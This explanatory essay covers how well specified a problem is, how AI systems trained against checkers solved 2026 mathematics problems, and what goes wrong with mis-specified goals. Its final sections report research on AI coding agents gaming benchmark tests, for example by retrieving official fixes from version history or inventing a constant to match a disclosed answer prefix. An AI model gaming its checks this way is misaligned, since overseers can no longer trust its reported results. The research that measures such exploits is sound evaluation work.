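# Dividing work between people and AI by how well a problem is specified

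## What makes a problem well specified or under-specified?

A problem is well specified, or closed, when its statement fixes the goal, inputs and constraints, and there is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution. Adding a column of figures is a closed problem. A problem is under-specified, or open, when any of these elements is missing, ambiguous, undecided or in dispute. "Make the town centre more pleasant" is open in nearly all these respects. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued about the distinction since the 1960s, mostly using the terms "well-structured" and "ill-structured".

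A common recent proposal for teams of people and AI systems is to give the closed problems to the AI and have people turn open problems into closed ones. In an early version, Deloitte's *Reconstructing work*, people define the problems, machines help find solutions, and people check that the solutions are acceptable. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) describe the same arrangement for research in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. AI would take over the problem solving that fills much of a scientist's day, and people would keep "problem finding", which covers noticing that something is puzzling and working out which questions are worth pursuing. They present this as one option among several, and they worry that scientists who stop solving problems may lose the expertise they need to find them.

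Some evidence suggests that successful teams already work this way. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark of people and AI coding agents working together, teams that did well on medium and difficult tasks tended to split the job by phase, with the person resolving ambiguities and setting the direction, and the AI refining the approach and speeding up the implementation. On easier tasks, the AI mostly sped up the work.

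A specification is the statement of the problem that the solver receives, including the test for success. A checker is a procedure that applies that test to a proposed solution, such as a set of software tests or a program that inspects each line of a proof. Framing is deciding what the problem is, what counts as a solution, and what nobody may sacrifice to get one. Under the proposal, people frame the problem and give the AI a specification, and the AI finds a solution. This assumes that someone can tell a closed problem from an open one, which is harder than it looks.

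### Simon's six criteria

In the mid-1960s, Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of open problems. He classified problems by how much information the solver has about the starting state, the goal and the permitted ways of getting from one to the other. One of his cases was a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer began with hardly any constraints except that the result should be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it was itself only partly specified. The other constraints emerged as the composer worked.

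A few years later, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that nobody could formally define a well-structured problem. He instead offered six characteristics and counted a problem as well structured to the extent that it had some or all of them. Most of the six rely on the idea of a problem space, which is all the states a problem can be in and the moves between them. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) illustrates the idea with an old puzzle. Five missionaries and five cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds three, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank or in the boat. The whole space of legal arrangements fits on one page, where a reader can see that the shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

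Simon applied the criteria to problems at both ends of the range, including proving a theorem in formal logic and designing a house.

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it. The theorem passes, given a proof checker. An architect starts with no definite criterion for a good house, let alone a mechanical one.
2. A problem space can represent the starting state, the goal, and every other state that the solver might reach or consider. For the theorem, the space of grammatical formulas will more or less do, although it stops the solver from even considering an ungrammatical expression. For the house, the space would have to contain geodesic domes and A-frames, field stone and camel's hides, and also ice, which Simon reminds the reader somebody has tried.
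3. The space can represent the moves as well, both the legal ones and those merely worth considering. Rules of inference settle which steps in a proof are legal. A person may still work backwards from a formula that nobody has proved yet, so the legal moves do not determine the considerable ones. The architect has no list of moves at all, and may start from the floor plan, the façade or a list of needs.
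4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces. Here the theorem gets into trouble. A good prover may borrow a truth table, reason about the logic from outside it, or notice that an old proof resembles the one needed. On a strict reading, someone would have to define all these resources in advance. The house fails more plainly, because new alternatives keep breaking into any space that one might draw up.
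5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Logic has no outside world to get wrong. Architects build models because plans tell them too little, and the models fall short too. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody predicted what New York's air would do to the colour of the Seagram Building.
6. All of the above holds with practicable amounts of computation and search. The single steps of a proof are cheap, but the space is enormous, and the theorem provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems. In designing a house, some of the relevant information turns up late and almost by accident.

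So even the theorem, which is about as closed as problems get, does not satisfy the whole list without reservations.

### Why Simon found no sharp boundary

The criteria for a well-structured problem are matters of degree, and they depend on the solver as well as the problem. Whether a computation is "practicable", for example, depends on the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, its patience. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but a program cannot find it by searching the whole game, so it chooses the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose. Choosing one move by that score is a closed problem, but a whole game is a series of such problems, each of which depends on the opponent's last move. Simon therefore describes chess as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

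Whether a problem is well specified also depends on what the solver already knows. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) examined how people write up long pieces of work for a colleague and for an AI. For the AI, participants broke the goal into prescriptive steps, often with explicit criteria for judging the result. For a colleague, they described a broad aim and deliberately left the rest open. This is evidence of what people believe about AI, and those beliefs may be out of date, though they have a sound basis. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, observe that a request can be specific enough for a colleague who shares its cultural and historical background but too thin for an AI that lacks that background or cannot tell which parts of it matter.

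Simon wrote, admitting to a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (an ISP is an ill-structured problem). He meant that someone has to add the goal state and the list of moves while preparing a problem for a solver. An architect designing a house, for example, divides it into a floor plan and a structure, then divides the structure into support, roofing and utilities, and eventually reaches the heating. The architect then takes from memory or a handbook an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, a coldest expected night of minus 5, and a rate of heat loss through the walls. These figures create a closed problem that did not exist when the client first called. Simon saw the same thing in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each worked on a fairly well-structured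 piece, but the process as a whole met none of the six criteria for a well-structured problem.

Simon held that solving a problem is still real work after the problem has been structured. If solving were a formality, a person who received several tasks of the same kind in a row would find only the first one a problem. Simon did grant that people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction solving them afterwards.

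Ting and colleagues use Simon's distinction to mark off the part of research where AI often falls short, but Simon was arguing that AI would need no new kind of process to handle ill-structured problems. It would need only a large store of relevant knowledge and a way to retrieve it at the right moment. His 1973 forecast does not settle what today's models can do, but his argument does not support the claim that open problems belong to people by their nature.

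### Are design problems a different kind of thing?

The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel thought Simon's continuum left out a real distinction. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Goel (1992) compared design problems with a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD plus GERALD must equal ROBERT. He put most weight on the nature of the constraints. The rules of a puzzle or game define it, so a player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. But most constraints on a design are negotiable, so an architect can persuade a client who wanted a new house to renovate the old one without breaking the rules of design.

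Goel then looked for this difference in transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked. An architect, a mechanical engineer and an instructional designer each spent two to three hours on a design brief, and he compared their transcripts with published ones from two students solving the letter puzzle. Explicit deduction accounted for 41% of the statements in the puzzle transcripts and 1.3% in the design transcripts. The architect divided a post office into 34 parts and attended to only 7.4% of the possible connections between them, while one of the puzzle solvers had 6 parts, one for each column, and attended to 20% of the possible connections. The designers decided when they had finished. They also sometimes tried to change the brief to suit their expertise better, which makes no sense in a puzzle.

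The study had only five participants, three experienced professionals and two undergraduates. Comparing two extreme cases also cannot show that there is a gap in the middle. Goel conceded that the difference is hard to see in single states and moves, and emerges only in a more abstract description.

*Creative brains* (Goel, 2014) describes an experiment that gives a cleaner contrast because it changed the specification but kept the room the same. Participants saw a plan of a conference room with some tables and chairs. In the closed version, they had to satisfy requirements such as placing the long table parallel to the screen and using all the furniture. In the open version, the room had to be "spacious" and enable collaboration, and they could use whatever furniture they liked. Participants took longer over the open version.

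Evidence also comes from brain injury. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of standard tests, yet could no longer produce designs and had to retire. Goel's research links open problems to the right prefrontal cortex. In one study from *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, participants rearranged the letters IKFEN to make the word "knife", a word for a kitchen utensil, or simply a word, and loosening the instruction engaged that region. The patient studies are weaker evidence. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* notes that in an earlier comparison of left and right frontal patients by Goel's group, more than two-thirds had penetrating head injuries, which often cause diffuse damage that ordinary scans miss.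 At most, this work suggests that people draw on partly different abilities for open problems, and it doesn't show whether a machine must do the same.

Reed, who had worked with Simon in the 1970s, reviewed four decades of such research and agreed with Simon. He accepts that design problems have a distinctive profile, with incomplete starting and goal states, no right or wrong answers, and constraints that come from law and money as well as physics. But he finds that people use the same basic operations across the whole range of problems, such as setting subgoals and drawing analogies, and apply them differently as problems become more open. Some of his best evidence comes from the middle of the range, including a puzzle in which the solver must move a single match to correct the Roman-numeral equation III = III + III. The answer is III = III = III, and most people struggle because they do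 not know whether two equals signs are allowed. When the experimenters told people that they were, the puzzle became better specified and as easy as the others in the set.

The evidence so far seems to favor Reed's reading, though Goel's point about negotiable constraints still holds. One sentence was enough to make the match puzzle well specified because somebody already knew the rule, but nobody could write such a sentence for the post office until a client and a designer had agreed on what it should say.

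### Four ways a problem can be open

To see what an under-specified problem is missing, suppose a town library asks an employee or an AI to write a new timetable of opening hours.

The timetable depends on how many evening hours the staff contracts permit, which the request leaves out but the personnel office knows. When somebody has the missing information, the remedy is to look it up or ask for it. Asking for missing information or for permission is called clarification. In Goel's design sessions, the experimenter played the client and answered every question but volunteered nothing, so designers had to ask for any missing information. Sometimes the person who has the information cannot easily put it into words. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows a paper's main contribution but can state it only after several drafts. In such cases, a draft to react to can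 help the person express what they could not say in answer to a direct question.

The request also calls for the library to "open late on Fridays", which is ambiguous because it could mean staying open into the evening or not opening until noon. The remedy is to show both readings to the person who wrote it. This gap is easier to overlook than a missing number, since each reading makes sense by itself and neither side feels a need to ask. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. Listing the possible readings does not resolve vagueness, so even after everyone agrees that "late" refers to the evening, somebody still has to specify a closing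 time, such as nine o'clock.

Then it turns out that the director has not decided whether the new hours should attract more visitors or save money. No answer exists yet, so a direct question will get some reply, but perhaps not one that the director will stand by after seeing what it entails. It is better to lay out a few possible timetables with their costs and let the director compare them. Fourati and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at the results, and realises that the goal should be a warm neighbourhood café. They argue that in such cases people form their standard of success by comparing the options.

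Fourati and colleagues accept that a cleverer system would have guessed the preference of someone who knows what they want but cannot say it, but they argue that someone whose standard changes as they look at the options had no such preference to guess beforehand. Their argument is conceptual, and they grant that poor articulation or an ordinary change of mind could look much the same to an observer as a changing standard. The director needs to see the options in any of these cases.

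Finally, a problem can be under-specified because the people involved want different things. Suppose students want the library open in the evenings, parents want Saturday mornings, and the staff want neither. Each group may know precisely what it wants and may have said so plainly, so neither more information nor a closer reading of the request will settle the disagreement. Someone with the standing to decide has to do so, under a procedure that the losing side can contest. Public planners call the worst problems of this sort "wicked".

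Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider what happens when an AI fills this kind of gap as if it were one of the simpler ones. Platforms have models decide what counts as "hate speech", and employers may have them rank who is "qualified". In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts". When people legitimately disagree about a term and a model returns a single reading, the problem looks settled, but the people who would ordinarily have argued the point have lost their say. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object only where the disagreement served a purpose, since a model that never settled on a reading would be useless.

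Mixing up the remedies causes problems even in a small case like the library's. A public consultation about what the staff contracts say would waste everyone's time. If someone asks the director to "clarify" the dispute between parents and students, the director will give a clear answer and may not notice that it decides the dispute.

### Complete, correct and easy are different things

A problem is mis-specified when its statement is complete but the stated goal differs from what people want. If the library asks for the timetable with the most opening hours per pound of staff cost, the problem is closed, but its best solution may be to open when staff are cheapest and nobody comes. Checking that solution against the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the specification.

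A closed problem can still be hard. Simon's example was the General Problem Solver, an early program that could start on any problem that came with a test for the solution and a set of operators. Some of these problems have no solution, and others take an impractical number of steps to solve. Simon's sixth criterion for a well-structured problem blurs this distinction a little, because it requires the computation to be practicable. For dividing work, it is better to keep a problem's difficulty separate from how well it is specified, because a stronger solver can make a hard search feasible without settling which of two goals the director prefers.

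How well a problem is specified is separate from how hard it is to solve. Checkers has short, exact rules and a clear way to tell who has won. But according to Reed, Jonathan Schaeffer's unbeatable checkers program, announced in 2007, took hundreds of computers and nearly two decades because the board allows some 500 billion billion arrangements. A mathematical conjecture can also go unproved for generations, even though its statement is exact and a proof checker could verify a proof. The dinner invitation "Come round one evening" leaves out the date, the food and the number of guests, yet most people handle it very well because many different dinners would do.

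## Why are AI models strong on well-specified problems?

A closed problem comes with a test for its solution. During training, developers can run that test automatically on millions of a model's attempts and reinforce whatever produced the successful ones. Later, when somebody wants a particular problem solved, a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. These two uses of the test explain much of why AI systems settled mathematical questions in the second half of 2026 that people had failed to answer for decades.

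### Training against a checker

Researchers call the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described using it to train its R1 model on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The developer begins with a language model that can already write plausible solutions, and with a large stock of problems that each have a checker. In one common version, training then repeats these steps:

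1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say sixteen. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker tests each attempt. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If four of the sixteen pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25.
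4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The model can learn to solve a problem without being shown how, because an attempt that succeeds in a way no one has written down earns the same reward as a textbook solution. A bad step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the good step that made up for it, but over many problems this mostly averages out, since bad steps are more common in failed attempts.

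If all sixteen attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all sixteen pass. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, and developers need harder ones as it improves.

They also need a checker, which is why the library timetable is a poor training problem. No program can check whether the opening hours suit the town. People could grade the timetables, but that would be slow and expensive. Another model could grade them cheaply, but training against a fallible grader also reinforces any answers it wrongly scores highly.

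### Many attempts and one that passes

If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, the chance is 2% for one attempt, about 50% for 35 attempts, and about 98% for 200.

That figure is the chance that at least one of the 200 attempts is correct. On average, four are correct and 196 are wrong, so a person who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random has a 2% chance of being right, the same as if the system had tried once. Choosing the most common answer can help when answers are short, such as a single number. But if a model is wrong 98% of the time, this works only when no single wrong answer comes up as often as the right one. Long proofs rarely match word for word, so there is no obvious way to tell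 which answer is most common.

An unreliable checker also removes much of the gain. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted solution is correct is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%. Making more attempts does not improve this, because correct and wrongly accepted solutions increase in the same proportion. If the checker accepts only one wrong solution in a thousand, the chance rises to 95%. So for hard problems, where p is tiny, the share of wrong solutions the checker accepts must be even smaller. Proof checkers can meet that standard, but few human reviewers could.

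The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by one model often fail on the same problems. Suppose the model has a 4% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 200 attempts solve only about half of the problems, even with a perfect checker. If every attempt repeats the first, 200 attempts solve no more problems than one.

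Trying different ideas reduces this correlation but doesn't guarantee success. In August 2026, Anthropic set its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 other instances of itself, while the people in charge offered little beyond encouragement. The run did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a lesser result about the function the hypothesis concerns, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the result, while Claude and another employee prepared a machine-checkable version. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no way for these approaches to prove the hypothesis. If he was right, p was zero for all of them, and more attempts along the same lines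 would also have failed.

### The results of late 2026

AI models have improved quickly on difficult mathematics problems. FrontierMath is a set of such problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

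The people who write a benchmark already know the answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of a result that nobody had known how to prove. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, and in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

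#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about where the zeta function equals zero. The location of these zeros limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days, and worked on it with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. On November 20, 2026, he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper.

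The code is in Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check and recheck proofs by hand. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean's users also maintain Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

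The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it, along with much of the theory it needs. A prover who also writes the formal statement can end up with a correct proof of something other than the hypothesis, but here people had written the statement before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

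A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check, documented in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

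None of these programs can establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody has to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines clause by clause and finds that only the line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib. Three others, about a wider family of functions, were new in Alpöge's release. In two of those, a strict inequality excludes zeros that lie elsewhere, so changing one "less than" to "less than or equal to" would have made the claim false.

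People also have to work out why the proof works. On the day of the release, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He put a proof with a human-readable paper first and the Riemann proof last. One expert who had read Alpöge's short description of the argument told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." In this case, at least, a checker led mathematicians to accept an argument they would have rejected on their own judgement.

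#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could be vastly faster than ordinary ones on random inputs, which almost never contain the hidden patterns that most dramatic quantum speedups exploit. They turned this question into a conjecture about polynomials, which Aaronson (2026) dates to 2009 in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. It concerns polynomials of degree d whose n variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial's value varies by a fixed amount across the inputs, the conjecture says that some variable must have an influence of at least 1/poly(d), where influence measures how much flipping that variable tends to change the result. The bound may shrink as the degree grows, but not as the number of variables grows. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that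 if the conjecture is true, quantum computers can have at most a polynomial advantage on most inputs when answering yes-or-no questions, measured by how many times the computer reads the input.

In 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the conjecture while running a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system had a complete argument on the third day and then improved it twice, and that every version passed the proof checker Lean.

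PSI published its own Lean formalisation, so people had to check that it matched the 2009 conjecture. According to InternetUA, the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version and the mathematician Jim Halverson checked the proof further. Four researchers who had proved a special case began studying the proof and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

### Had people already done the hard part?

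A sceptic could object that these problems were well specified only because people had spent decades specifying them, and there is much truth in this. Aaronson and Ambainis began with a loose question about when quantum computers help, found a precise claim that would settle it, and proved that it would. By the time PSI's system started work, the remaining problem was a statement about polynomials that a machine could check. Similarly, someone had to think of asking where the zeta function is zero, and much later someone had to write that question in Lean.

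In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI might now "solve" mathematics, as many people believe it solved chess and Go. The comparison works for proving a single theorem, where the goal is clear, as it is under the rules of chess. It doesn't extend to choosing what to prove, because no rule of mathematics determined which conjecture Riemann should make.

The objection goes too far if it implies that solving the problem was a formality. Mathematicians had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years but could not prove it, and they did not think a proof was close. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

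The experts who know a question best sometimes expect the wrong answer. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and computer scientists have tried since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. The method taught in school gives 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the answer was 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that 9/4 is achievable and in November that nothing lower is. Aaronson had not expected ruling out 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. The human statement of the problem made the answer checkable but gave little help in finding it.

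Solving these problems also involved much structuring. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original Riemann proof. The rest built the tools for it, including many mature theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. Simon's strictest reading of a closed problem would require all these tools to be defined in advance, but Alpöge and Claude built them as needed. Most of the underlying ideas still came from human number theory.

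It is hard to say how much of the structuring Claude did. Quanta Magazine judges that the Riemann result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. OpenAI's October release, by contrast, contained hundreds of results, and Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that most came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence that a model can prove a finished statement with little human help, but they are not evidence that it could have supplied the statement, because people had already stated every problem on such a list well enough to test.

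### Does the skill carry over to work without a checker?

Training against a checker changes the parameters a model uses for all its work, so some of the benefit should carry over to work that can't be checked automatically. Rechecking a doubtful step, for instance, is as useful in a budget as in a proof. But a checker that tests only whether a proof is valid gives a clear proof the same reward as a confusing one.

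The proofs of 2026 offer a rough test of this, because many of them came with written explanations that no machine had checked. One of OpenAI's October results was a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards that result for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. Torres describes another case, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof, so the Lean proof gave readers no assurance about the written one.

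Prose may be bad only because nobody tried hard to make it good. Moshkovitz asked Astra, OpenAI's model, about one construction in the paper, and it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from across the text. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge decided he could not produce anything readable, so he did not try to keep the Lean proof short.

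The Riemann proof became much shorter once somebody made that the goal. Volunteers first tried to trim it by automatically deleting unused code, but Jay reports that they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a rewrite of about 76,000 lines. Shortening a proof is nearly a closed problem, because anyone can count the lines and Lean can check that the new version still proves the theorem. Sernau's group also published a documented "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, but no program can certify that it is readable.

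Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language has gone much more slowly than rewriting it in Lean. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide for human readers, and the draft grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. Its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and it lists what remains to be written. A few days is a short time to explain a proof of this size, so this is a harsh test.

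There is also evidence that the skill carries over to proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day that Alpöge announced his result, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in prose and without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but Torres recounts that by the end of that day, readers had written to Vakil with problems that AI models had helped them find. Lean could not have checked the draft without a translation, so the models must have been working more like a human referee. However, an objection is fairly easy to test once someone has pointed to the page, and there is no record of how many false alarms the readers discarded before writing to Vakil.

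All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where even the unchecked work stays close to a definite standard. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, but gives no data. A direct test would train only one of two copies of a model on checkable problems, then have people judge wedding plans from both without knowing which copy wrote which. The proofs are no substitute for this test because they come from finished systems whose developers combined several kinds of training.

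## What goes wrong when a specification is complete but mistaken?

A mis-specified problem can satisfy every condition for a closed problem, and a stronger solver may then make the result worse.

The solver looks for the solution that scores highest under the specification, which may not be the one most valuable to the people who wanted it. The harm done by the mistake is the difference in value between the best solution available and the one people actually get. If score and value rank ordinary solutions in much the same order, the mistake does little harm while the solver considers only ordinary solutions. When the library asks for the most opening hours per pound, a weak solver that can only move an hour here and there may find some savings that nobody minds, but a strong solver that searches every possible timetable will find the one that leaves the library empty.

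A solver that makes many attempts against an imperfect checker can also pass without solving the problem. False passes make up a larger share of all passes as problems get harder, and on an impossible problem every pass is false. A stronger solver produces correct solutions more often, but it may also be better at finding flaws in the checker.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, using the records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 White patients at an academic hospital. The program used insurance data, excluding race, to predict what each patient's care would cost in the following year. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the extra help.

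The program met its specification. Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and a perfect predictor of cost would have reproduced this difference.

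The researchers then simulated a selection in which patients with equal scores were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data, and a version that predicted health as well as cost removed 84% of it. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. Cost would have been a reasonable target if the programme had existed only to save money, but it was a mistake here because the health system wanted to find the patients who most needed help.

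### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers review and then merge or send back. Coding benchmarks replace this review with automatic tests, often the ones that came with the original human fix.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its pull requests and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four included too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original tasks had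 taken.

In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four real maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted 68% as a full score. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

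The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The study is stronger evidence that the tests leave out things maintainers care about than that models cannot provide those things.

Tests can also demand too much. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass, while others require details that the instructions don't mention. Yet the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.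 Lenient tests explain some of these passes and lucky guesses may explain others, but some agents had found the answers.

### How often do agents exploit a flawed test?

Luo, Luu and colleagues looked for this in records of successful attempts on five benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They had AI judges read each record, and counted an exploit only if the evidence showed how the agent had evaded the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the evasion was relevant to its grade. The table gives their September 2026 results for SWE-Bench Pro.

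| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |

Most often, the agent found the official fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible. In a more ingenious case from another benchmark, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant that made its own answer begin with them.

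The rise up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 fits the idea that stronger solvers find more of what a test's author overlooked. The fall afterwards is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment, because runs may have differed in their access to the version history and the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. Luo and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only about 7 points of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

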